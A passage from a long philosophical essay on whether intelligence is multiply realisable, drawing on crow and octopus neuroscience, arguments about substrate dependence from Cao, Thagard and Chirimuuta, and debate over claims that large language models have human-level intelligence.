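In the third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues looked at enhancers, the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular kinds of cell. They trained deep learning models to recognise the enhancer patterns that mark each cell type, and used the models to compare chickens with mice and humans. The results broadly agree with the atlas. Inhibitory neurons had very similar patterns across species, while excitatory neurons varied. The closest match among excitatory neurons was again between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the cortex.

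García-Moreno thinks that Karten and Puelles were both right, which seems fair because Karten described finished circuits and Puelles described how they form. None of these studies used crows, which is a bigger limitation here. Chickens and crows have the same general brain plan, but their lineages separated long ago, and the excitatory neurons of crows may have changed further since. The circuits are also similar only in their wiring, which makes it likely that they do similar things but doesn't prove it.

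### Three tests of the claim

Birds and mammals do similar things with brains that differ in several respects. But as the watches showed, not every difference counts.

Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to argue in 2000 that two things are different realisations of a kind only if they differ in a way that affects how they do their job. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, and nor are two that differ only in being steel or aluminium, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork in the same way.

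Shapiro then raised a dilemma. If two mechanisms share most of the properties that matter to the job, they are not really different realisations. If they share few of them, hardly any interesting laws will hold for both, so they will seldom form a worthwhile kind. All mousetraps catch mice, for example, but he calls laws like this "numbingly dull".

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro turned the point about relevance into a test. With psychology as the science of the shared ability and neuroscience as the science of the mechanism, it has four conditions:

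1. Psychology classes the two systems together.
2. Neuroscience classes them as different.
3. The features that make neuroscientists separate them are among the features that give both systems the ability.
4. The neural variation is more than the counterpart of a variation in the ability itself.

In their phrase, the two must be "differently the same". Eyes can pass this test. For example, a camera eye like ours uses one lens to project an image onto a retina, while an insect's compound eye has many small units, each pointing in a slightly different direction. Both let an animal see, but their designs make them do it in different ways. The ferrets with redirected visual nerves fail the test because the rewiring mainly explains why they see worse.

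William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different objection in 1999, arguing that philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. People and octopuses share hunger if it is defined as whatever makes an animal look for food, but their brain states differ if any difference between neurons counts. Multiple realisation then follows from the choice of descriptions. Bechtel and Mundale thought that mental and neural kinds would match up across species if both were described at the same level of detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists map the human brain largely by studying other animals, which would make little sense if each species' brain worked differently.

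The table applies all three ideas to the bird data.

| Level | Birds and mammals | Shapiro: does the difference affect how the job gets done? | Polger and Shapiro's test | Bechtel and Mundale: where does a difference appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure for simple decisions | Apparently the same | No difference found, apart from speed | Fails condition 2 | Only at a fine grain |
| Wiring of the main circuits | Similar | Not as far as anyone knows | Probably fails condition 2 | Only at a fine grain |
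| Arrangement of neurons | Clusters or layers | Perhaps affects speed | Unclear on conditions 3 and 4 | At a medium grain |
| Excitatory neurons | Mostly different types | Possibly, but nobody has shown how | Best candidate; condition 3 is open | At a fine grain |
| Inhibitory neurons | Mostly the same types | Little difference to consider | Fails condition 2 | Only at a very fine grain |
| Embryonic origin | Different | No, since it concerns how the parts formed | Fails condition 3 | At a fine grain |

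The lack of layers, the most famous difference, is a weak candidate. It may matter no more than which metal a corkscrew is made of. The difference is also smaller than it sounds, since *NSF Workshop Report* cites evidence of layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. Tight packing of neurons may matter more. *Bird brains* suggests that small, densely packed neurons help to make birds' processing fast. But if packing explains only why crows decide faster, it fails condition 4 for the same reason as the ferret case.

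Excitatory neurons are more promising. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types." If so, this type of circuit has at least two realisers. Polger and Shapiro's criteria also require the two types of neuron to contribute to the circuit's work in different ways, for example by accumulating evidence through different electrical properties, and a profile of active genes doesn't show whether they do.

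The test may be too strict. Carrie Figdor, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers the biologists' notion of degeneracy, which requires only that structurally different elements can perform the same function. Crows and monkeys come much closer to meeting that standard. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that condition 4 would exclude many cases in which living systems keep working despite changes in their parts, which are among the things biologists most want to explain. Both objections have some force, though a looser standard makes multiple realisation a less striking discovery.

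Bechtel and Mundale's charge fits some popular accounts of crows very well. "Crows count, and they have no cortex" describes behaviour coarsely and anatomy more finely. If both are described coarsely, crows and monkeys are alike, since they estimate small numbers using number-sensitive neurons in the pallium. A finer description of both shows that they decide at different speeds and use different types of cell. At both levels of detail, differences in the brain go along with differences in the ability.

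But nothing tells us when two descriptions in different sciences have the same grain. Kenneth Aizawa also has a good answer to the idea that a specific enough description will always separate the cases. He points out that different changes can cancel out and leave exactly the same result. For example, a pallium half the size of another, with neurons packed twice as densely, contains the same number of neurons, so describing the number more exactly would not separate the two.

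### Octopuses

Octopuses, which were Putnam's own example, are more distantly related to us than crows are. Our last common ancestor with them was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that vertebrates have few ways of building an intelligent brain, while outside the vertebrates it is "a wild west". Apart from having neurons, octopus brains have cognitive structures that look nothing like ours.

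Here the mechanisms clearly differ, but it is harder to show that the abilities are the same. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from tanks. In his review of Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Other Minds*, Polger adds that they learn from reward and punishment and appear to play with objects. He nevertheless takes the book to support his doubts about multiple realisation, which requires creatures that are psychologically just like us but physically different. Octopuses, he writes, are "kind-of-the-same, and kind-of-different" in both respects.

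Even the eye, which Putnam used as evidence that evolution might produce the same structure twice, is not a clear example. Mark Couch points out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. He thinks that when scientists discover a physical difference like this, they usually look for a functional difference and often find one.

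Distantly related animals can also be alike at a very fine level. John Bickle argues that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all turn short-term memories into long-term ones through the same chain of chemical signals inside neurons, in which a protein called CREB acts as a switch. Octopuses may well use this chain too, since they are molluscs like sea slugs. Aizawa replies that the proteins in the chain and the DNA that codes for them vary between species, so the argument about grain arises again at the level of molecules.

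Crows and octopuses are both awkward evidence for multiple realisability. A crow's abilities are easier to match with a monkey's than an octopus's are, but the crow's circuits are also similar to the monkey's. An octopus's nervous system differs much more from ours, but so do its body and way of life, which makes it hard to say exactly which ability we share with it.

### One identity for crows and another for humans

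Suppose that crows and humans do share an ability and realise it differently. An identity theorist can still fall back on Lewis's reply, that such identities are relative to a kind of creature, and on Kim's local reductions. Kim's version puts the kind of creature into the bridge law:

Among creatures with structure *S*, one has mental state *M* exactly when it has physical state *P*.

For crows, *P* might be a pattern of activity in the NCL, and for humans a pattern in the prefrontal cortex. The two laws are consistent, and neuroscientists could discover each separately. Kim thought this kind of species-specific reduction was normal in science and all that anyone could reasonably want.

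It is hard to say how narrow *S* has to be. Kim admitted that it would probably be narrower than a species. Each of Moll's three crows had its own way of handling the stick, and Liao and colleagues found that a program trained on one crow's calls was little use for predicting another's. These differences are behavioural, but they make differences between individual brains likely. Terence Horgan went further and suggested that a mental state might have different realisers in one person, even at a single moment. If *S* had to be narrowed to one crow on one day, the result would hardly count as a law.

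Bickle answers with the example of a gas. The molecules in a jar can have countless arrangements and speeds at the same temperature, yet temperature in gases is a textbook case of reduction. The reduction works because the mean kinetic energy is the same in every case. Similarly, neurons could differ from crow to crow without preventing reduction, so long as some overall quantity, such as the rate at which evidence accumulates, stayed the same.

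This is a good answer, but it makes the local laws look less necessary. If the right quantity is accumulated evidence, monkeys have it too, and one law might cover both crows and monkeys. Patricia Churchland suggested something like this in 1986, proposing that scientists might find a common property at a level between single neurons and psychology. An identity theorist could welcome that as a general identity. But a signal that rises with the evidence and triggers a choice at some limit is not obviously confined to neurons, since a chip could have one too. The identity seems to depend less on biology as it covers more species.

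### Kim's argument from jade

In 1992 Kim published a further argument against the idea that a property with very different realisers could be a proper scientific kind. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and finds that they all have some property, she seems to have good evidence that all jade has it. But if she then discovers that every piece was jadeite, she has no reason to expect the same of nephrite.

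Philosophers call a property "projectible" if observed instances are evidence about unobserved ones. Jadeite and nephrite are projectible, but jade is not, because "jade" just means "jadeite or nephrite". Kim argued that mental kinds are like jade. If pain has one physical basis in humans and a quite different one in molluscs, we can learn nothing about pain in molluscs from tests on humans, and there can be no general laws of pain. He supported this with the principle that an instance of a mental property has only the causal powers of its physical realiser, so instances with different realisers have different powers and belong to different scientific kinds.

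If he is right, the same problem applies to intelligence too. There might be separate sciences of human and crow intelligence, but the general notion Coelho Mollo wants would support no discoveries of its own and so would fail his requirement of distinctiveness.

Fodor replied in 1997 that Kim was wrong to compare pain to jade. "Jade" is only a name for two minerals, but pain has a role of its own, and it is up to scientists to find out whether that role supports laws. He thought they had already found many such laws, since the special sciences consist of them. He admitted he could not explain why different mechanisms produce the same regularities.

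Block offered an explanation in the same year. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thing that did so would need much more structure than a teacup has. The laws of nature limit how something that performs a given function can be built, and evolution, design and learning select among the possible ways. Very different realisers may therefore have more in common than the property that defines the kind. Tosches's remark about vertebrate brains is a biologist's version of this idea.

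Crows provide a small test of the argument. Long before Liao's experiment, researchers knew that when people and monkeys estimate number, their errors are usually small and grow with the number. If "estimates number" were like "jade", those results would have been no guide to crows, but crows showed the same pattern. Laws about the size of errors are also much more interesting than "mousetraps catch mice". *BAYESIAN INTEGRATION MECHANISMS UNDERLIE NUMERICAL JUDGMENTS IN MONKEYS AND CROWS* (Jannasch, 2026) reports a deeper similarity, which is that both species seem to judge number in a Bayesian way, by combining what they perceive with what they already expect.

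Kim and Shapiro could answer that the laws hold for both crows and monkeys because the two use the same procedure, so their realisers are alike in the respects that matter. They may well be right, but they would be conceding that a kind can support laws across brains with different cells and a different layout, which is all a general science of intelligence needs. A shared procedure would also weaken the case for different realisers in the functional sense. The case in the structural sense would be less affected, though Polger and Shapiro would ask what the different parts contribute.

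Colin Klein's example of brittleness suggests that only some findings about primates will apply to crows. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but most of what materials scientists learn about brittle steel doesn't apply to brittle glass. Klein thinks that when a general science does seem to describe a kind like brittleness, it often describes an idealised model that real things only approximate. The accumulation of evidence could be a model of that sort, applying to both crows and primates, while the details of each would need separate study. Measurements from primates alone would have predicted the crows' errors about number quite well, but would have been wrong by a factor of two about how quickly crows decide which way the dots are moving.

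## Replacing neurons: arguments that function depends on material

Crows and monkeys have different types of brain cell, but both think with neurons. Philosophers have long used a thought experiment to argue that a mind could do without neurons. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in your brain with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The surrounding cells receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and you talk and move as you would have done. The surgeon then replaces the rest of your 86 billion neurons one by one. Your brain now has the same functional organisation as before but no neurons.

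Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, trace this argument to Tom Cuda and David Chalmers, who used it to argue that a silicon brain could be conscious. Their use of it relies on trusting the patient's report that her experience hasn't changed. An argument about intelligence doesn't need her report if the criterion is behavioural, because it is enough that she still solves problems as well as before. Block's objection to the stored-answer machine wouldn't apply either, since the chips would interact as the neurons did instead of looking up answers. The argument about intelligence therefore depends on whether anyone could make a chip that does everything a neuron does.

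### What the chip would have to do

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that neurons do much more than fire. In the simplest picture of the brain, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and either fires or doesn't, which a chip could easily do. Cao asks only whether other materials could realise the brain's functional organisation and leaves conscious experience aside, so her argument bears directly on intelligence. The table lists some of the processes she draws on and what each would require of a replacement.

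| Process | What it does in the brain | What a replacement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Makes the neuron release chemicals at synapses, its junctions with other neurons | The same timing and the same chemicals |
| Nitric oxide release | Sends a gas through cell membranes to act inside nearby cells | A way to make the gas and to respond to it |
| Release of ATP and adenosine | Carries signals between cells, using the molecule that supplies their energy and one of its breakdown products | A metabolism that uses and releases the same molecules |
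| Regulation by astrocytes | Adjusts synapses through cells that don't fire; in fruit flies, these cells directly control startle responses | An exchange of chemicals with astrocytes |
| Plasticity | Alters how the neuron will respond in future | The same changes, at the same rate |

If a chip fires whenever the neuron it replaced would have fired but releases no nitric oxide, a neighbouring neuron that relied on the gas may fail to strengthen one of its connections. That neighbour then does not fire when the next signal should have triggered it, and the difference spreads to other neurons. An engineer could add a tiny gas supply, but the chip would also have to sense the gas from its neighbours, release adenosine as it used up energy, and respond to many other chemicals. A chip that did all of this would be very like a neuron.

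Cao thinks the brain's evolutionary history explains why. Neurons evolved from cells that were already burning fuel and repairing themselves, and some of the chemicals involved in that work became signals as well. This makes it hard to separate the part of a neuron that processes information from the part that keeps it alive. Replacing a signalling chemical with a similar one may not work either. Neurons have receptors for guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, but its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

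Even real neurons behave differently outside a living animal. According to Cao, neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors, and neurons in slices of brain tissue often fall into rhythms rarely seen in living animals. If moving a neuron to a dish changes what it does, a chip is unlikely to match it exactly.

A chip that simulated the chemistry instead of containing it would have to simulate an enormous number of protein interactions as fast as the real ones occur. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computing. The chip would also have to turn the results back into real molecules, or the remaining neurons would not respond to them.

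Cao is still a functionalist, and Pelczar contrasts her view with Block's more recent one. Block thinks biology contributes something to the mind, or at least to consciousness, besides the functions it performs. Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else can perform those functions. If another material could perform them all, she would have no reason to deny it a mind.

### Which functions matter for intelligence

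Cao makes a strong case that nobody could replace a brain neuron by neuron, but it is less clear how many of these functions matter for intelligence. Caffeine offers a small test because it works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors, so a coffee drinker has lost part of one of the signals in the table. She may be more alert or more jittery, but she can still handle new problems, pursue her goals and learn. Adenosine affects how she behaves, but it doesn't seem to be what makes her behaviour general or flexible.

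This is a much smaller change than removing every chemical signal, which would kill her, but it shows that a signal can be part of how a brain functions and still matter little to the property in question. Similarly, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues reported in 2018 that an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Cao's own claim is also limited, since her doubts concern the whole collection of states and processes that make up a typical creature's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities in restricted conditions, and she cites artificial networks that recognise objects as fairly successful alternative realisers of one such capacity. General intelligence falls somewhere in between, because it is much broader than recognising objects but doesn't include being sleepy, hungry or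 in a bad mood in the way that humans are.

She also warns that being able to speak, print or act on the same answer doesn't show that problem-solving is multiply realisable, as some people argue it does. A chess move can be output as pixels on a screen, a voice saying "Knight to Q4" or a piece moving across a board, but only because we can translate one form into another. The process that chose the move might still have just one possible realiser.

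That is a good reply to people who want to draw conclusions about the process, but a behavioural criterion for intelligence concerns only the outputs. If a brain and a chip both choose sensible actions in enough kinds of circumstances, both satisfy it, even if their internal processes have almost nothing in common. Cao's argument is a bigger problem for a functional criterion, but only if it requires the brain's organisation in fine detail. She accepts that such fine-grained functionalism leads towards a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mind.

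Cao's criticism removes one argument for intelligence in other materials, but it doesn't show that such intelligence is impossible. A horse's muscle fibres couldn't be replaced one at a time with engine parts, because each part would have to run on blood sugar and contract in step with the fibres around it. Yet a horse and a tractor can both pull a plough. Pober and Schwitzgebel, who accept the criticism, make a similar point about consciousness in beings unlike us, but the point about intelligence doesn't depend on their conclusion.

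### The cost of thinking

A system might perform the right functions in principle but need far too much energy to do so. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, uses this against substrate independence, the hypothesis that thinking doesn't depend on any particular kind of physical implementation:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
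2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses around 20 per cent of the body's energy. Thagard accepts a theory that early humans could support larger brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy for the same amount of foraging. Yet the brain runs on only about 20 watts. In 2020 Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, which is 25 million times as much and roughly the output of a nuclear power station.

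He also applies the point to the surgeon. Chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, they work at different speeds, and they run on electricity instead of glucose. Artificial hearts show how hard such replacements are. Surgeons first implanted a Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only temporarily, partly because of problems with durability and power supply.

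Thagard concedes that his argument is not strictly deductive. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. In that sense, a car's range depends on whether it has a petrol engine or a battery, but it is a car either way. His evidence supports the third step if that step means that material affects how fast a system can think and how much energy it uses. To refute multiple realisability, he would need to show that systems made of other materials can't think at all.

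Tipping points are Thagard's best answer. An animal that runs short of energy starves rather than just thinking more slowly, and a neural network made of toilet paper, his example, would be too slow and fragile to be of any use. This rules out toilet paper, but the argument is weaker against silicon. Thagard himself describes TrueNorth, an IBM chip with a million artificial neurons that uses only 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion such neurons would need about 6 kilowatts, or 300 times what a brain uses. The real figure would be higher, since the artificial neurons are much simpler than living ones and the chips would have to communicate with one another. Even so, the energy gap between brains and machines clearly depends a good deal on how the machines are designed.

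Energy also constrains animals and machines differently, because an animal has to find its own food whereas a data centre draws on a power grid. A definition of intelligence that required thinking to use little energy would favour systems that evolved under scarcity, and so would violate the requirement of origin-neutrality. Thagard doesn't propose such a definition. He says his argument leaves artificial intelligence possible, and concludes that we can't simply assume that computers could take over human thought processes.

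### Is computation independent of its medium?

Many philosophers think that material can't matter much because the brain is a computer. Gualtiero Piccinini gives the most careful version of this view. He holds that brains literally compute and that computation is "medium independent", meaning that a computing process responds only to certain differences among the things it handles, whatever those things are made of. In Morse code, for example, the message depends on the difference between short and long signals, so a lamp, a whistle or a pencil can carry it.

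Medium independence is stronger than multiple realisability. People can make mousetraps in many ways, but every mousetrap has to deal with mice. A computation can use any kind of input and output, as long as the relevant differences are there. Piccinini argues that the spikes by which neurons communicate are like this, because what matters is how often they occur, not the chemistry that produces them. He also takes the success of artificial networks that model the visual system as evidence that the same computation can run in a different medium.

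Polger and Shapiro accept for the sake of argument that the brain computes, but deny that multiple realisability follows. In some places Piccinini defines medium independence in terms of multiple realisability, so using it to prove multiple realisability would be circular. In others he defines it as depending on only some physical properties, which is true of most causal processes. A ball's colour does not affect how it rolls down a slope, for example, but that does not make rolling a computation. If a computation requires certain differences between the parts of a signal, everything that performs it must be physically alike in that respect. Polger and Shapiro add that the identity theory is compatible with computation, since it allows brain states to compute.

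Polger and Shapiro seem right that "the brain computes" does not establish "anything could think" without further argument. But being physically alike in one respect can be a very weak condition, as an example of Putnam's shows. A square peg one inch wide won't go through a round hole one inch across, whether the peg is wood or steel. Polger and Shapiro reply that this is either pure geometry or depends on a physical fact, that the peg and board are rigid. Yet oak, steel and glass are all rigid. If intelligence required a physical condition as broad as rigidity, they could call that condition its physical basis, but a theory of intelligence would still cover both brains and chips, which is all that multiple realisability requires.

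Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), thinks that philosophers should ask what could run in another medium in practice rather than in principle. She calls a system's functions practically medium independent if a formal description of the system accounts for everything researchers have found the system can do, and someone could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material.

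A desktop computer meets both conditions, but Chirimuuta argues that the brain does not. Engineers can run artificial neural networks on silicon, but these networks leave out the brain's chemistry, including the processes that govern how quickly animals learn. A description of every molecule would leave nothing out, but it would require too much computation for anyone to run.

Chirimuuta also gives a general reason to expect the brain's function to depend on its material. She uses the example of signalling with a forearm. If the only signals are "up" and "down", one arm carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm carries four bits, which would otherwise take four arms. The second code is more efficient because it exploits how arms move, which also makes it hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy and materials.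 Chirimuuta concludes that natural selection would have favoured codes that exploit the particular chemistry of living cells, and that such codes won't transfer to silicon without using an unreasonable amount of resources.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson replied to an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that physical properties obviously affect how neural tissue computes, but that a computation is still a formal procedure which isn't specific to any one material. Chirimuuta answers that this makes the claim true by definition, so we learn nothing about brains from it. Nobody has shown that the brain carries out a formal procedure in this sense, and even if it does, running it outside the brain might take a data centre the size of Asia.

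Chirimuuta's argument about efficiency is a plausible explanation of why brains are so hard to copy. How it bears on intelligence depends on her second condition, which covers every cognitive capacity researchers have found in the brain. A theorist of intelligence could replace it with a weaker one, requiring only that the description account for Coelho Mollo's four features of behaviour. The example of the arm doesn't show that meeting this weaker condition would take too many resources in silicon. Chirimuuta concludes that digital hardware can't feasibly support *human-like* general intelligence, which for her includes consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" kind of information processing that we might want to call intelligence.

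### Does intelligence require life?

Enactivists go further than Cao or Chirimuuta and hold that only living, self-maintaining systems have minds. The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the cell needs to make more membrane.

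On this view, only a self-maintaining system has anything at stake. A bacterium that finds no sugar will eventually fall apart, so sugar is good for the bacterium itself. Nothing is good or bad for a thermostat, and its target temperature matters only to the people in the room. If intelligence requires goals, and a system can have goals only if something is at stake for it, then no lifeless machine is intelligent, however well it performs.

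Unlike the arguments about chemistry and energy, this one concerns intelligence as such. Enactivists can accept Coelho Mollo's condition about goals and argue that machines have no goals of their own. But people pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and some people die for them. Enactivists therefore need to explain why a system must be struggling to survive to have goals at all. They can answer that such goals first arose in creatures that had to stay alive. That may well be how they originated, but machines might acquire goals in another way.

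Even if enactivists are right, their condition concerns organisation, not neurons or carbon. A robot that repaired itself and found its own power might satisfy it, and so might alien organisms. Pober and Schwitzgebel review evidence that life could use different chemistry from ours, such as molecules with a carbon backbone and many silicon atoms, in sulphuric acid instead of water. They argue that such life could evolve complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, which they define without mentioning consciousness. This is speculation, since nobody has found alien life, but it suggests that "only living things are intelligent" is compatible with the structural reading of the multiple realisability requirement. Defining intelligence to require life would still break origin-neutrality, but discovering later that life was necessary would not.

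Two well-known defenders of the link between life and mind are mainly concerned with experience. Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but his conclusion is limited to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, also concentrates on subjective experience, but he rejects the usual claims about the multiple realisability of human-like mental states and thinks functionalists can reject them too. His position is close to Cao's, and like hers it leaves room for intelligent systems whose states are not human-like.

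### Prediction by creatures with bodies

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, propose an account of biological intelligence that emphasises bodies more than chemistry. On their view, intelligent behaviour is adaptive control that reduces uncertainty in a changing environment where information is limited. A creature has to predict events and the effects of its actions accurately enough to act without wasting energy.

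They divide accuracy into trueness and precision. If food lies 10 metres away, an animal whose guesses are 4 and 16 metres is right on average, so its predictions are true but not precise. An animal that guesses 13 metres every time is precise but not true, and will always go too far. Good prediction can also save an animal travel. A rat in a Y-shaped maze at first explores both arms on foot. Later it pauses at the fork, and neurons in its hippocampus become active as if it were already running down one arm, so it can try out the choice without making the journey.

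Accurate prediction also has to transfer to new situations. Poth and colleagues think that creatures with bodies achieve this through "re-concretisation", fitting an abstract lesson to the concrete details of a new case. A ballet dancer who takes up salsa, for example, can draw on her sense of balance and timing. A language model might describe the steps correctly, but it lacks the feedback from a partner's hand that would guide its movements. Poth and colleagues conclude that current AI systems re-concretise badly because they are not coupled to an environment as organisms are.

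Poth and colleagues present this primarily as a view of biological intelligence, so it is a local theory that needn't exclude other kinds. It doesn't require neurons either. Their example of control compares a thermostat with a mammal. In the thermostat, a sensor produces a voltage, an amplifier compares it with the desired value, and a heater reduces the difference. In the mammal, temperature-sensitive neurons send signals to the hypothalamus, which compares them and triggers shivering or sweating. The two systems run the same loop in very different materials. The account does require interaction with an environment, but a machine can have that. Poth and colleagues describe AI systems as going inert after producing an output, but the programs that played the ARC-AGI-3 games saw the result of each move before choosing the next.

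Their strongest evidence against AI systems is behavioural. They cite a case described by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which an image-recognition network seemed to have learned to tell photographs with animals from those without. Further tests showed that it relied on blurred backgrounds, which are common in close-up pictures of animals, and that it failed when the background was sharp. Under a behavioural criterion, this failure of generality would count against the network whatever it was made of and whether or not it had a body.

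## Language models judged by their behaviour

If an image network's failures count against it under some criterion, a machine's successes must count in its favour under the same criterion. Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that these models have now succeeded often enough to be credited with human-level intelligence.

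### The case from behaviour

The four researchers, all at the University of California San Diego, start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In extracts quoted by *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they argue that any precise threshold would be arbitrary but that some cases are clear. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. The calculator lacks breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They also require depth, meaning strong performance within each domain.

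Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, writes that they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, superhuman ability, or similarity to human beings. The last point is close to the multiple realisability requirement, because they regard the human brain as only one form of cognitive architecture.

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that a colleague understands from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues sort this kind of evidence into three tiers. For the lowest, the Turing test, Johnson cites an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The middle tier requires expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads, and the top tier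 requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 the researchers credited the best models with the first two. The third now looks less remote. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move.

Chen and colleagues can be read as making an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. Read this way, their argument doesn't have to depend on behaviourism, although Patrick Lin, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thought it did. For a behaviourist, no later discovery about the speaker could change the verdict, whereas on this reading, learning how a system works could favour a different explanation. Chen and colleagues therefore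 can't treat mechanism as irrelevant, even though they require no particular one.

Their definition of general intelligence also fits badly with species-neutrality, because it takes human tasks as the measure. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that they define it this way while accusing critics of an anthropocentric bias. An alien might be very intelligent and still fail the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds more fault with the question than with the argument, but makes the related objection that the comment slides from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters less if we read the comment as a comparison with people rather than an account of intelligence in general.

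### Bodies, parrots and world models

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. Some are about reliability, such as models' tendency to make things up, and others are about autonomy or a sense of self. Four directly concern what a system consists of or how it works.

Against the view that intelligence requires a body, they mention an alien who communicates by radio, a brain kept alive in a vat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that Hawking was still an embodied person with aims of his own. Conner thinks people who require a body usually do so because they think intelligence needs feedback from an environment. His correction is fair, but it replaces the need for a body with a functional requirement that a machine can meet, as the programs that played ARC-AGI-3 did.

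They answer the objection that a model's intelligence would be "alien" by denying that intelligence has to work as ours does. Of their replies, this one most directly defends neutrality about mechanism.

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training text, and so must fail on problems that are truly new. This combines a claim about mechanism with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has fared badly. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter wrote that models can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them, and that nobody had reason to expect original proofs from them. Within the year, models were producing some. Another commenter had already warned that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply, because in a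 space with as many dimensions as language, nearly every new input lies outside the training examples. A critic could keep the claim about mechanism and drop the prediction, but would then have to explain why recombining patterns is a bad way to solve new problems if it solves them.

The fourth objection is that models lack an internal representation of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go under other conditions. This condition is too weak, because Block's stored-answer machine could also hold answers to "what if" questions, and nobody would say that it had a model of anything. Ali Hasan notes that the reply also conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word.

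### The asymmetry objection

Alfredo Vannacci raised a more general problem in a letter to *Nature*. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. People formed the concept of intelligence from human minds, which are natural phenomena that nobody fully understands.
2. When we attribute intelligence to people, we have no rival explanation of their behaviour.
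3. Engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which is the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction.
4. That principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without supposing that they understand anything.
5. So behaviour that supports attributing intelligence to people does not support attributing it to language models.

Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, but thinks that showing a system has it would require evidence that the system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

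The argument mentions both origin and mechanism, and we can find out which matters by changing them separately. Suppose a network identical to GPT-6 Astra had evolved on another planet, and scientists had worked out that it ran on next-word prediction. The rival explanation would still be available, so the objection would stand even though nobody had built the network. Now suppose engineers had built a machine by a process they could not follow, and nobody knew its operating principle. The objection would lapse for lack of a rival explanation, although the machine was artificial. So the objection is about mechanism, or more exactly about what we know of it. The argument's first step adds little, because people formed the concept of flight by watching birds and insects, and the concept applies to aeroplanes too.

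An objection of this kind is compatible with a neutral theory. The multiple realisability requirement rules out defining intelligence in terms of a particular mechanism, but knowledge of a mechanism can still be used as evidence. Someone who discovered that a chatbot was reading out stored replies would be right to change her mind about its intelligence.

Vannacci's argument would also count against human intelligence. If neuroscientists one day found a neural mechanism that fully explained human behaviour, by Vannacci's standard we would lose our reason for calling people intelligent. But explaining how something produces intelligent behaviour does not show that it lacks intelligence.

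The fourth step is also doubtful. "Optimised to predict the next word" describes how engineers trained a model, much as "selected for reproductive success" describes how evolution shaped us. Neither phrase explains how a person or a model does long division. Vannacci concedes that a model's internal complexity makes its steps hard to retrace, but an explanation of its answers would have to include those steps. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful".

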